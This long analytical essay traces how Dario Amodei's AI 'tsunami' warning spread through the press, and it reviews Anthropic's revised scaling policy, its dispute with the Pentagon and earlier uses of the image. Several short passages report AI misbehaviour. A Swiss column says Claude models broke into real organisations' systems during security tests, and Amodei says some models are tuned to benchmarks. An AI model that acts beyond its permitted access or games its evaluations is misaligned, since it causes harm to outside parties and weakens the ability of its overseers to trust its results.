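The Spanish-language technology site WWWhat's New discussed why the tsunami metaphor frightens people. It also called the podcast "WTF Is", while the Indian stories that named the podcast called it *People by WTF*, so its source was more likely American than Indian. The name alone isn't enough to tell whether that source was Fortune or Futurism. Small differences in wording, such as "these explanations" versus "explanations like", are often lost in translation, so a wrong name is one of the few clues left to a translated story's source. It is unclear whether the story reached Greek and German readers by the same route.

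Amodei gave European journalists little local material. He mentioned Europe once, in a technical remark about where to put data centres, and the tsunami was much easier to write about. Kamath, who was investing in an Indian data-centre business, had asked whether countries would start to charge more for their data. Amodei said that Europe had already passed laws requiring personal and proprietary data to stay within a country's borders, and that this was one reason to build data centres around the world. He overstated the law. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data out of the bloc, but its general rules do not require the data to stay within each member state.

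Outlets in different countries emphasized some of the same subjects. Fortune led with power, but TelecomLive had already reported, from the teaser, that Amodei did not want the future of AI to rest with a small group of leaders. NDTV's video summary and Futurism's report both focused mainly on danger. Indian outlets gave more attention to jobs and the IT industry because Kamath had asked about Indian jobs and firms. The headlines probably reflect readership more than nationality, since Fortune's readers follow business and wealth while TelecomLive's work in technology.

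### Amodei on China's models

Neither Fortune nor Futurism reported what Amodei said about Chinese AI. The subject came up when Kamath asked about open-source models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. Kamath mentioned two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM-5, whose results had impressed him. He asked what value Anthropic's research had if the makers of those models could get close to its quality by working backwards from its models' answers, and whether a start-up in India should always choose open source.

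Amodei replied that many of these models, "particularly the ones that come from China", are "optimized for benchmarks" and "distilled from the big US labs". Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

These are separate accusations, and Amodei gave evidence only for the first. He said some of the models had scored very highly on the usual software engineering tests but "did a lot worse" on a test that its makers had kept private. Comparing the two scores is a sensible way to look for tuning. A developer can train a model on problems similar to those in a public test until its score rises faster than its general ability, but can't do this for a test the developer has never seen.

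A lower score on the private test is not enough, though, because that test may just be harder. Readers would also need to know how far the American models' scores fell, but Amodei didn't say, and he didn't name the test. Such a result also couldn't show distillation, since a model that had learned from Claude's answers might still do well on unfamiliar problems. Anthropic would need other evidence for that, such as records of who had been using its models and how.

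Anthropic had just made the accusation formally. The blog post *Anthropic's Two-Front War* cites an article that the company published on 23 February, "Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks", and describes it as accusing China of stealing Anthropic's technology. The full episode came out the next day. Amodei had recorded his remark earlier, but by the time it was public, a journalist interested in distillation had a more substantial document to report on. This may be why Fortune and Futurism ignored the remark, although neither was writing about China anyway. Angelo did name China once, as the home of some of the few labs that "dominate AI development", which ranks the Chinese companies higher than Amodei did in the interview.

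Amodei also had a commercial interest in the answer. Kamath was asking on behalf of people who might build on a free Chinese model instead of paying for Claude. Amodei told him that customers strongly prefer quality and that, within a range, "price doesn't matter that much". He compared this to hiring, where the 10,000th-best programmer in the world is very skilled, but an employer would still want the best one if they could have them. In his view, having the smartest model is the only thing that matters in the long run.

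If so, distillation should worry Anthropic less than it does. A copy of today's best model is no longer the best once the original's maker releases the next one, and on Amodei's account customers will pay for the next one. Two of his colleagues, Nicholas Marwell and Sholto Douglas, later took a quite different view in a podcast conversation. The Chinese site Huxiu reported it on 3 October under the headline *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), which translates as "Anthropic's core technical leads say distillation will ruin frontier research, and the US-China AI race will not pause unilaterally". Marwell argues that distillation can reproduce only the current frontier, while moving the frontier forward takes enormous investment. A single training run might one day cost anything from ten billion dollars to a trillion. If anyone can copy the result cheaply, the company that paid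 for it cannot earn the money back.

Marwell's and Amodei's arguments can both be right, depending on how long copying takes. A developer can charge high prices while it stays ahead, but if its lead lasts only a few weeks, it may never recover its costs. Huxiu's article says that models now lose their value within months, which leaves developers fairly little time to earn their money back.

The two relevant Huxiu articles are about later interviews, so they cannot show whether Chinese reports of the Bangalore conversation included the remark about benchmarks and distillation. They do suggest that the remark would not have been too awkward to print, since the October article's opening summary includes Marwell's objection to distillation without a rebuttal. But that summary is less pointed than what Amodei told Kamath, because it refers to copying by "anyone" and does not accuse Chinese companies.

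The earlier article, Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (18 June 2026), summarises a different interview with Amodei and describes his opinion of China bluntly. It reports that he thinks authoritarian rule combined with AI would produce a dystopia, worries about the security risks of China's open models, and wants the United States to restrict AI chip exports to China and keep its lead. A short note warns readers that his remarks have never been very friendly to "the great Eastern power" and tells them to judge for themselves.

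Both articles first appeared on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, one from the technology publisher InfoQ and the other from an account called Web3天空之城, or "Web3 Sky City". InfoQ labelled its text a translation and adaptation, and Web3 Sky City advertised a "full text version" of its interview. Chinese readers can therefore read much of a long American interview in translation, without relying on reports from Fortune or an Indian news agency. Anyone translating the Kamath episode this way would have had access to the passage on Chinese models, which comes late in the conversation.

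## Why did Futurism mock the warning, and does its criticism hold?

Futurism published Landymore's report on Friday 27 February, three days after the full episode came out. The short report contains six complaints about Amodei and Anthropic, some much stronger than others.

Landymore opens by joking that Amodei has many credentials but nobody at Futurism knew he was a meteorologist. The joke raises a fair question about whether Amodei is the right person to make this forecast. His company is building the next models, so he knows more than almost anyone about what they can do, but he also has a lot to gain if people believe him. Most of Landymore's report is about what he has to gain.

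Landymore also objects that, according to Amodei, if you doubt him, you are "simply lying to yourself". This is harsher than Amodei's wording but a reasonable reading of it, because people who see a tsunami and explain it away are deceiving themselves. The comparison leaves out people who have looked carefully and concluded, for good reasons, that the thing on the horizon is a trick of the light. Amodei was fairer to such people elsewhere, giving Patel odds and naming the kinds of task on which he might turn out to be wrong, but Kamath's listeners heard only that the doubters were making up explanations.

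Landymore summarises the forecast less fairly, writing that the wave will arrive "as the tech surpasses human intelligence". Amodei had said that models were close to reaching the level of human intelligence, and Landymore quotes him saying so in the article's next paragraph.

### Do frightening predictions help to sell AI?

Futurism's report mainly criticises the warning as hype. Landymore groups Amodei with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that AI will wipe out whole categories of jobs, and Microsoft's head of AI, who expects agents to automate virtually all office tasks within a year and a half. Landymore argues that such predictions, though they sound bad for business, "reinforce a fatalistic attitude toward the tech" by suggesting that it will inevitably improve.

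The more familiar version of this criticism is that warnings work as advertising, because a machine that could endanger civilisation sounds powerful. Amodei answered that version in the interview. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he told Kamath that calling your own models dangerous is "not an effective marketing strategy" and dismissed the opposite view as the sort of thing people come up with in conspiracy theories. He did not answer Landymore's version, because Kamath had not put it to him.

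Amodei offered no evidence that warnings are bad marketing, and whether they are probably depends on the kind of warning. A bank choosing an AI system will not be attracted by the news that it might deceive its users or help a terrorist. But if Amodei warns that AI could soon do half of all entry-level office work, he is also telling the bank what it would be buying. Claims like this can attract investors too. Kamath put Anthropic's value at $380 billion or $400 billion and its revenue at $15 billion, a ratio of about 25. Investors pay that much only if they expect enormous growth, and human-level AI within a few years would be an excellent reason to expect it. So Amodei is probably right that talk of danger is bad marketing, but talk of capability may be good marketing, and the tsunami passage contains both.

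At least one consultant has used the passage to sell services. Mythos (2026), the consultant's web page, quotes it, warns that most people will be caught in the surge, and then offers direct access to someone "already on high ground" who can help readers build AI agents into their work. The quotation has the same ellipsis as Futurism's, and the page also mentions the same stock sell-off and dropped pledge. The consultant most likely took all of it from Landymore, and so used a report that mocked AI hype to write an advertisement.

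Some evidence from the same week, which Landymore does not mention, also counts against the hype criticism. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published the day before the Futurism report, Amodei told the Pentagon, a paying customer, that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. A chief executive who only wanted to make his product sound powerful would be unlikely to have said so in public. The statement is compatible with the tsunami passage, where Amodei said that human-level AI was close, not that it had arrived.

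Landymore's criticism about fatalism is stronger, at least when applied to the tsunami image, which Amodei chose himself. Nobody can stop or slow a tsunami, and people on the beach can only run uphill. But the image misrepresents Amodei's own position, which is less fatalistic. He complains that governments have not acted, which would be pointless if nothing could be done, and he told Kamath that the industry "might need to occasionally slow down a bit", probably for a time, in order to steer.

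Landymore gives reasons to distrust Amodei's motives but none to think that the models will stop improving, so the criticism doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. An oil company, for example, gains when people believe that demand for oil will rise, but demand may still rise.

### Claude Cowork and the software shares

Mythos writes of Amodei, "He's the one building the wave," and Landymore's fourth complaint is the same. Landymore's example is Claude Cowork, whose release set off the sell-off of software shares and, according to Landymore, also shook the wider market. Kamath had been trying the tool, with Claude connected to his email, calendar and files.

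Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the sell-off shows that many investors thought Cowork, or something like it, might soon replace existing software, not that it had already done so. Landymore does not point out that this is awkward for Amodei, who had complained that society did not recognise what was coming. Some investors had seen an office tool and sold shares because of it. Traders are not the public or the government, and they were worried about software companies' profits rather than the risks Amodei had in mind, but they were not dismissing the coming change as an illusion.

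In the interview, Amodei did mention the fear behind the sell-off. He said there was "a lot of worry that AI could replace SaaS", meaning software that companies rent by subscription, but that AI could strengthen those businesses if Anthropic worked with them. Kamath was not reassured, and asked what would stop Anthropic from building a better version and taking his revenue if he built a successful application on Claude from the JP Nagar district of Bangalore.

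Amodei advised against building a mere "wrapper" around Claude, because anyone could copy it. He thought fields such as biology and finance were safer, since they need knowledge or compliance work that Anthropic would find inefficient to take on. But he added, "We're not going to promise never to build first-party products." Claude Code, he said, began as a tool for Anthropic's own programmers and had made the company a very strong competitor in coding. He more or less concedes Landymore's point that Anthropic is playing a major part in the disruption, which might make him reckless but doesn't show that his warning is wrong.

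### Talk of conscious models

Landymore also accuses Anthropic of treating its models as people. Landymore calls it a stunt that the company let Claude publish its "reflections" in a Substack newsletter, and says the company is "consistently dangling the possibility" that the model may already be conscious. Anthropic does have this tendency. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN report on the Canadian news site CP24, notes that Anthropic has described itself as the AI company with a "soul". It also reproduces a post by Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, about an internal document that colleagues had nicknamed the "soul doc".

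When Kamath asked about consciousness in this interview, though, Amodei said he did not think today's models were conscious. He said nobody knows what human consciousness is, but he suspects that it emerges in systems complex enough to reflect on their own decisions, and that AI models will one day be conscious under most definitions people would accept. He also described what Anthropic calls an "I quit this job" button, which lets a model end a conversation. He said models rarely use it, and mostly when someone presses them for very violent or brutal content.

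Landymore argues that speculation about AI consciousness plants the idea that AI is on an inevitable path to superintelligence. It may have that effect on some readers, but a machine could be conscious and still quite stupid, or outperform every scientist alive without feeling anything. Speculating about his models' inner lives would therefore be an indirect way for Amodei to persuade people that they were about to become all-powerful.

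### "Judge us by our actions"

Kamath had raised much of this in the interview, and more politely. He asked whether AI executives had to project humility for business reasons, whether regulation would protect the leading companies from newcomers, and whether Amodei resembled a rich man complaining about capitalism. Kamath had also been in the room at Davos when Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talked about keeping AI from changing things too quickly. He said such talk "creates more distrust than trust" on social media, because nobody there believes that anybody wants to do good. He thought Anthropic might do better to admit openly that it has shareholders and wants a profit.

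Three days after the episode came out, Landymore accused Anthropic of "feigning concern", much as Kamath had predicted. Amodei had rejected Kamath's advice and asked people to judge the company by what it does.

Amodei's main example was from 2022, when, he said, Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Anthropic released the model only after someone else had started one. Amodei believes that the world "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. The release dates fit his account, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude in March 2023. It is harder to establish whether fear of an arms race was the only reason for the delay, and nobody can measure the months gained. This is still his best example, because the company seems to have given up something valuable.

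Amodei also said that Anthropic's position on chip policy had made some of its suppliers "very angry". He named none, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had been angry. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported for Fortune that an Nvidia spokesperson had accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic replied by defending export controls on chips. Those controls anger a supplier, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so supporting them is not purely a sacrifice for Anthropic.

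Nvidia's charge differs from Kamath's. Kamath was worried about start-ups, and the revenue exemption in SB 53, the California disclosure law, addresses that worry. But the exemption doesn't depend on whether a company gives its models away, so it does not help a large developer of open models. In the podcast interview that Lichtenberg was reporting on, Amodei responded to the objection about open models by calling open source a "red herring", because nobody can read a large language model the way a programmer reads code. That describes how open models differ from open-source code, but it doesn't settle whether rules would burden the makers of open models more than they burden Anthropic.

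### What Anthropic had promised

Amodei asked people to look at Anthropic's actions, so it matters a great deal that the company then replaced the policy containing its safety pledge. It did so on Tuesday 24 February, the day Kamath released the full episode. Landymore describes the pledge as a promise not to train or release a model without guaranteed safeguards, and says dropping it undermines the company's whole reason for existing.

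The pledge dates from September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was meant to set safety measures before anyone needed them. If a model became able, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or stop if it could not do so in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever safety procedures fall behind. That text only implies the promise, but in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company sums up its 2024 revision as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which is close to Landymore's paraphrase.

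The pledge had some effect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also became a foundation for SB 53 and other laws. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says the old one pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on those safeguards in May 2025.

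The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, and grade its own progress. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts will review the report in some circumstances.

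Anthropic has retained some of its commitments to delay. An appendix lists the conditions for doing so, which apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could achieve two years of AI progress in one.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
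| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |
| A careless rival is close behind | No commitment to delay |

The bottom row is not in Anthropic's appendix, but it follows from what the appendix leaves out. It is also where a promise to stop would matter most. In a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argues that the industry is already in a similar situation, with companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" that would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

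The new policy would probably not have required the 2022 delay that Amodei offers as proof of Anthropic's good faith, even if that early Claude had counted as highly capable. He told Kamath that a couple of other companies could see the power of the models at the time, so by his account Anthropic held back without a clear lead.

### Why did it change the policy?

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make AI safe by itself. It argues that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research, which could lead to "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that holding Claude back in 2022 gained the world a few months. Both could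 be true if rivals are closer now than in 2022, but Anthropic would have to show that a delay of a few months is no longer worthwhile.

The company also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it is hard to raise the alarm over such uncertain results.

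Some of the safeguards were also unachievable. For its most advanced models, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop the best-equipped state hackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of such security as "currently not possible".

The employee who led the rewrite also makes an argument less flattering to the company and more persuasive. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. The employee does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but says the pressure was real. A rule that penalizes a company for reporting honest results can bias how the company measures its models.

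The same argument also shows what the public has lost. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to stop. By its own account, the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The employee says the new policy requires a company to publish risk reports and roadmaps, but not to make them good. The employee hopes outsiders will compare them and embarrass the companies that do badly, though embarrassment is a weaker penalty than having to stop.

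According to the same post, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. This is close to what Amodei told Kamath, and it counts against the idea that the tsunami warning is only sales talk. The company's leaders removed a famous promise because they thought it would soon restrict them. If they had privately expected progress to stall, they could have kept it without giving anything up.

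### Was it hypocrisy?

Landymore contrasts the dropped pledge with Amodei's complaint to Kamath that there "certainly hasn't been action" on the risks. A few minutes earlier, Amodei had told Kamath that Anthropic's philosophy is to avoid making too many promises and that "we try to keep the ones that we make". That remark is much more damaging, because the episode came out on the day the company dropped its best-known promise.

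Amodei almost certainly knew about the change when he spoke with Kamath around the middle of the month. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises Time's report, says that he and the board approved the new policy unanimously, and the employee had been pushing for it for about a year. In July 2025, during that push, Amodei was still citing the old policy as evidence of the company's good intentions. Lichtenberg reports that he defended such policies on the *Big Technology* podcast and noted that Anthropic had been the first to publish one. A week before the Kamath episode, the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

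In the company's defence, it had always kept the right to revise the policy and, according to the employee, had specifically warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it had also enjoyed the credit for a firm promise. The employee concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

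So the charge that Anthropic broke its promise holds, at least for the promise as most people understood it. The charge that it feigns its concern needs more evidence. A company can be sincerely worried and still decide not to stop unless its rivals do, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. Those reasons support Landymore's complaint about fatalism better than anything in the tsunami passage does. A company that says it must keep going because its rivals will is treating their progress as inevitable.

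### Did the Pentagon force the change?

Landymore wrote that Anthropic had abandoned the pledge "amid pressure from the Pentagon" to relax its restrictions on how customers use its AI or lose a $200 million contract. Engadget had also connected the two stories, writing in *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* that together they "arguably paint a chilling picture". By the time the story reached Mythos, "amid" had become "under", which presented the Pentagon's pressure as the cause of the decision rather than its background.

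The timing is striking because Anthropic published its new policy on the day the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum. Anthropic had signed the contract, worth up to $200 million, in the summer of 2025. By 15 February, when Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) appeared, the two sides were openly at odds. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to back down. If he refused, Hegseth could cancel the contract, name Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence.

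But the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Those limits are part of its usage policy, which covers what customers may do with a finished model, while the pledge covered when Anthropic may train or release a new one. Dropping the pledge would have been a very odd concession to Hegseth, because it did not permit either of the uses Anthropic had refused.

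Work on the rewrite also began long before the ultimatum. The employee who says they pushed for it for a year has an interest in the matter, but the documents support that account. Anthropic published a 19-page policy, a safety roadmap and a first risk report together, which is too much to write in a day. CP24 reported that it was "not clear" that the events were related. In a CNN interview that SouthGATV posted as *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz attributed the shift to Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than to military pressure.

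Washington did influence the decision more broadly. Anthropic lists "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, and the administration threatening the company had helped create that climate. Anthropic may also have picked the date with the dispute in mind, though it is hard to see what it would have gained, since the timing made it look weak. The employee says the lack of regulation was nothing new and the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws.

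Amodei answered Hegseth on Thursday 26 February that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's systems are too unreliable and that proper safeguards do not exist yet. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered records, which the government may legally buy, into a full picture of any person's life. Landymore's report, published the next day, mentions the threat but not the refusal, so a reader would probably conclude that Anthropic had given in.

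The refusal is the kind of action that Amodei had asked Kamath to judge him by. How much it cost Anthropic is less clear. Even the full $200 million would be little more than 1 per cent of the $15 billion in revenue that Kamath mentioned. The supply chain label could have cost more, but Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected because the label applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts. The refusal still shows that he would defy a powerful customer over surveillance and weapons. Whether he would stop training a dangerous model is a separate question, which the new policy settles only in part.

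### How the dispute went on

President Trump and Hegseth carried out the threat before the end of February, and a formal letter followed on 4 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The courts have so far disagreed.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that Lin accepted the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, but found that the wider measures were "illegal and baseless" and violated the company's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest that it genuinely feared sabotage.

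Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

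On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The dispute was still open nine months after Hegseth's Friday deadline.

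### Why build what you fear?

The same doubts about Amodei's sincerity returned in September 2026, after he publicly called on AI companies to slow frontier development. In *Anthropic-Chef Amodei warnt vor KI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, Marc Kowalsky asks why Amodei works so hard to make AI more powerful if he really believes it may soon get out of control. Kowalsky writes that Anthropic has no intention of slowing down and is putting billions into computing power. He compares this to Ferrari warning about the dangers of speeding while launching a 1,500-horsepower car.

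The comparison is funny and partly right, but it leaves out the difference between driving slowly and asking for a speed limit. A carmaker that wants a limit for everyone can consistently keep building fast cars until there is one, because if it alone builds slow cars, its customers will buy from someone else. Amodei has taken roughly this position. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February that he and Hassabis had both suggested that no single company could slow AI down without help from regulators. But this argument only justifies keeping up with competitors, not trying to lead them, and Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic's goal was to stay "on the frontier".

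Amodei gave another reason for building AI on *Big Technology* in 2025. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later, according to Lichtenberg, the cure rate had risen to roughly 95 per cent. Amodei sees AI as the only way to solve problems in biology that are too complex for people, so he believes that delaying it also leads to deaths. This is a serious answer to Kowalsky's question, and it makes the charge of pretence less plausible. It also gives him a strong personal reason to believe that the danger is manageable, and he called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

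Kowalsky himself suspects a more ordinary, financial motive. AI agents have begun to do things their makers did not foresee, and Anthropic has admitted that Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Such damage can be expensive. If a toaster sets fire to a flat, Kowalsky writes, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by saying the toaster had developed unexpected abilities, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. On his account, Amodei prefers to talk about protecting humanity and agreeing on common standards, and those standards would also burden smaller competitors.

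The criticism may have some merit. A company that has followed an agreed industry standard usually has a stronger position in court than one that has followed its own judgement. Although Amodei could fairly tell Kamath that SB 53 spares small firms, Anthropic's wider recommendations are far more demanding than a disclosure law. For the most capable models, they would probably require security against well-resourced state hackers. Anthropic says in a footnote that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, but a small company with a very powerful model could not easily avoid the cost of that security.

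However, the timing weakens the liability theory as an explanation of the warnings, because Amodei had been talking about catastrophic risks for years before any Claude model broke into anyone's computers. The theory also fits badly with Landymore's view that frightening predictions are good for business. Bilanz portrays Amodei as trying to limit his liability for his product, whereas Futurism portrays him as helping to make its success look certain.

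## Did Bernie Sanders and others take the tsunami image from Amodei?

At Stanford University on 20 February 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, warned of an AI tsunami. The teaser for Amodei's interview appeared about two days later and the full episode four days later, so he cannot have taken the image from either. It is easy to assume that he did, because both remarks were in the news within a week and Sanders was citing Amodei on other matters at the time.

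The event took place on Friday 20 February. San José Spotlight (2026) gives this date in a photo caption, as does a Fox News article that Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who appeared with Sanders, wrote afterwards (Khanna, 2026). The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026) also puts the event on Friday evening. One of the student paper's captions gives Wednesday instead, but Sanders was in Los Angeles that day.

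### The town hall at Stanford

The event, titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?", drew a full house of more than 1,000. In *‘Slow this thing down’*, a Guardian report that Sanders's office posted on his Senate website, Gambino quotes Sanders as saying that Congress and the American people are "very unprepared for the tsunami that is coming".

Sanders had just come from meetings with technology executives. Neither he nor Khanna would name them, though Khanna told Gambino they were "senior leaders" at the "most prominent tech companies". Amodei or a colleague could have been among them and used the tsunami image in private, but there is no evidence of this, and Amodei had probably been in Bangalore only days earlier.

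Sanders had also made almost the same complaint the week before, without the tsunami image. VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, reported that on a press call he described Congress and the American people as "totally unprepared for the extraordinary transformations" that AI and robotics would bring. At Stanford he repeated the sentence but replaced "transformations" with "tsunami". On the same press call he referred to Amodei, Elon Musk and Jim Farley, the head of Ford, as business leaders who had talked about AI taking human jobs. So Sanders was already drawing on Amodei's statements, but on those about jobs, and he named him.

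At Stanford, Sanders repeated his call for a moratorium on new AI data centres, to "slow this thing down" until policymakers and the public catch up. Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, did not support the moratorium and wanted to "steer" AI instead. He favoured what he called a Singapore model, in which data centres would use renewable energy, use water efficiently, and have technology companies pay for the strain they put on local power supplies. He also presented seven principles for "Democratic AI", one of which was to make it easier for firms to hire people than to use AI agents.

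Three days later, Soave (2026) wrote in *Weekend With Bernie*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, that both men had warned students about the "tsunami", though the Guardian had attributed the word only to Sanders. Reason's readers therefore saw the AI "tsunami" presented as a left-wing politician's phrase the day before Kamath released the full episode.

### Earlier tsunamis

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), had been using the image for almost two years. On 13 May 2024 she told an audience in Zurich that AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence hitting labour forces like a "tsunami"* (2024). She expected AI to affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent worldwide within two years. *AI will hit the labor market like a 'tsunami,' IMF chief warns* (Confino, 2024) quotes her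 as saying, "We have very little time to get people ready for it." Her warning is closer to what Sanders said at Stanford than anything in Amodei's interview.

Georgieva returned to the image in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. IANS sent its report, *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* (2026), from Davos on 21 January. The Free Press Journal printed it early the next day, about a month before it printed the same agency's story on Amodei. On Friday 23 January, Georgieva used the comparison again on a panel, with the same figures of 60 and 40 per cent. Arise TV quotes her as expecting these effects "over the next years", rather than within the two years she had given before.

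Elon Musk used the tsunami image before Amodei's interview with Kamath. Alleyne (2025), in *Elon Musk Predicts AI 'Tsunami' Will Purge Desk Jobs*, reported on 11 November 2025 that Musk had told the podcaster Joe Rogan about a "supersonic tsunami" of AI that could soon wipe out desk jobs. Kamath then interviewed Musk on *People by WTF*, in an episode that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 30 November, before he interviewed Amodei. Musk repeated the phrase in January.

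The nearest match to Amodei's wording comes from the Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan, who wrote in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami* that "we are people on a beach seeing a tsunami coming at us". Six Foot Turkey's *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026), a blog post from Sunday 15 February, refers to the column as appearing "yesterday", which dates it to the 14th. Noonan probably finished it only a day or so earlier, because she mentions an interview that Amodei gave to Ross Douthat of the New York Times on Thursday.

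Noonan does not attribute the tsunami image to Amodei or to the AI executive Matt Shumer, though she discusses essays by both. She describes Amodei's January essay in a few paragraphs and gives more space to Shumer's "Something Big is Happening". She is grateful for what looks like careful, factual writing in Amodei's essay, but she also detects an undercurrent of "Ya can't say I didn't tell ya!" She thinks AI chief executives tend to be good at the kind of warning "that offloads responsibility".

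### What would show borrowing?

Anyone who borrowed the image from Amodei must have spoken after he did, but a later date proves very little because so many people were already using the word "tsunami". An explicit credit to Amodei would settle the question. Without one, the best evidence is wording so unusual that two people are unlikely to have thought of it separately. "Tsunami" and "coming" are too common for that. Amodei's version is distinctive because it includes people who look at the wave and call it a trick of the light.

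| Date | Who | Wording | Sign of borrowing from Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Georgieva, in Zurich | AI is hitting the labour market "like a tsunami" | None, too early |
| By 11 November 2025 | Musk, on Joe Rogan's podcast | "supersonic tsunami" | None, too early |
| January 2026 | Musk | "supersonic tsunami" | None, too early |
| 21–23 January 2026 | Georgieva, in Davos | A tsunami hitting the labour market | None, too early |
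| 14 February 2026 | Noonan | "people on a beach seeing a tsunami coming at us" | None, too early |
| 20 February 2026 | Sanders, at Stanford | "the tsunami that is coming" | None, too early |
| About 22 February 2026 | Amodei, in the teaser | A tsunami that people call a trick of the light | His own remark |
| 23 February 2026 | Soave | "tsunami", in quotation marks | None, credits Sanders and Khanna |
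| After the interview | Zen Revista, in a paper's abstract | Amodei's comparison of AI to a tsunami | Names him |
| 4 June 2026 | The Irish Times, in an essay | A "wave" or "tsunami" of technological change | None, cites other people |

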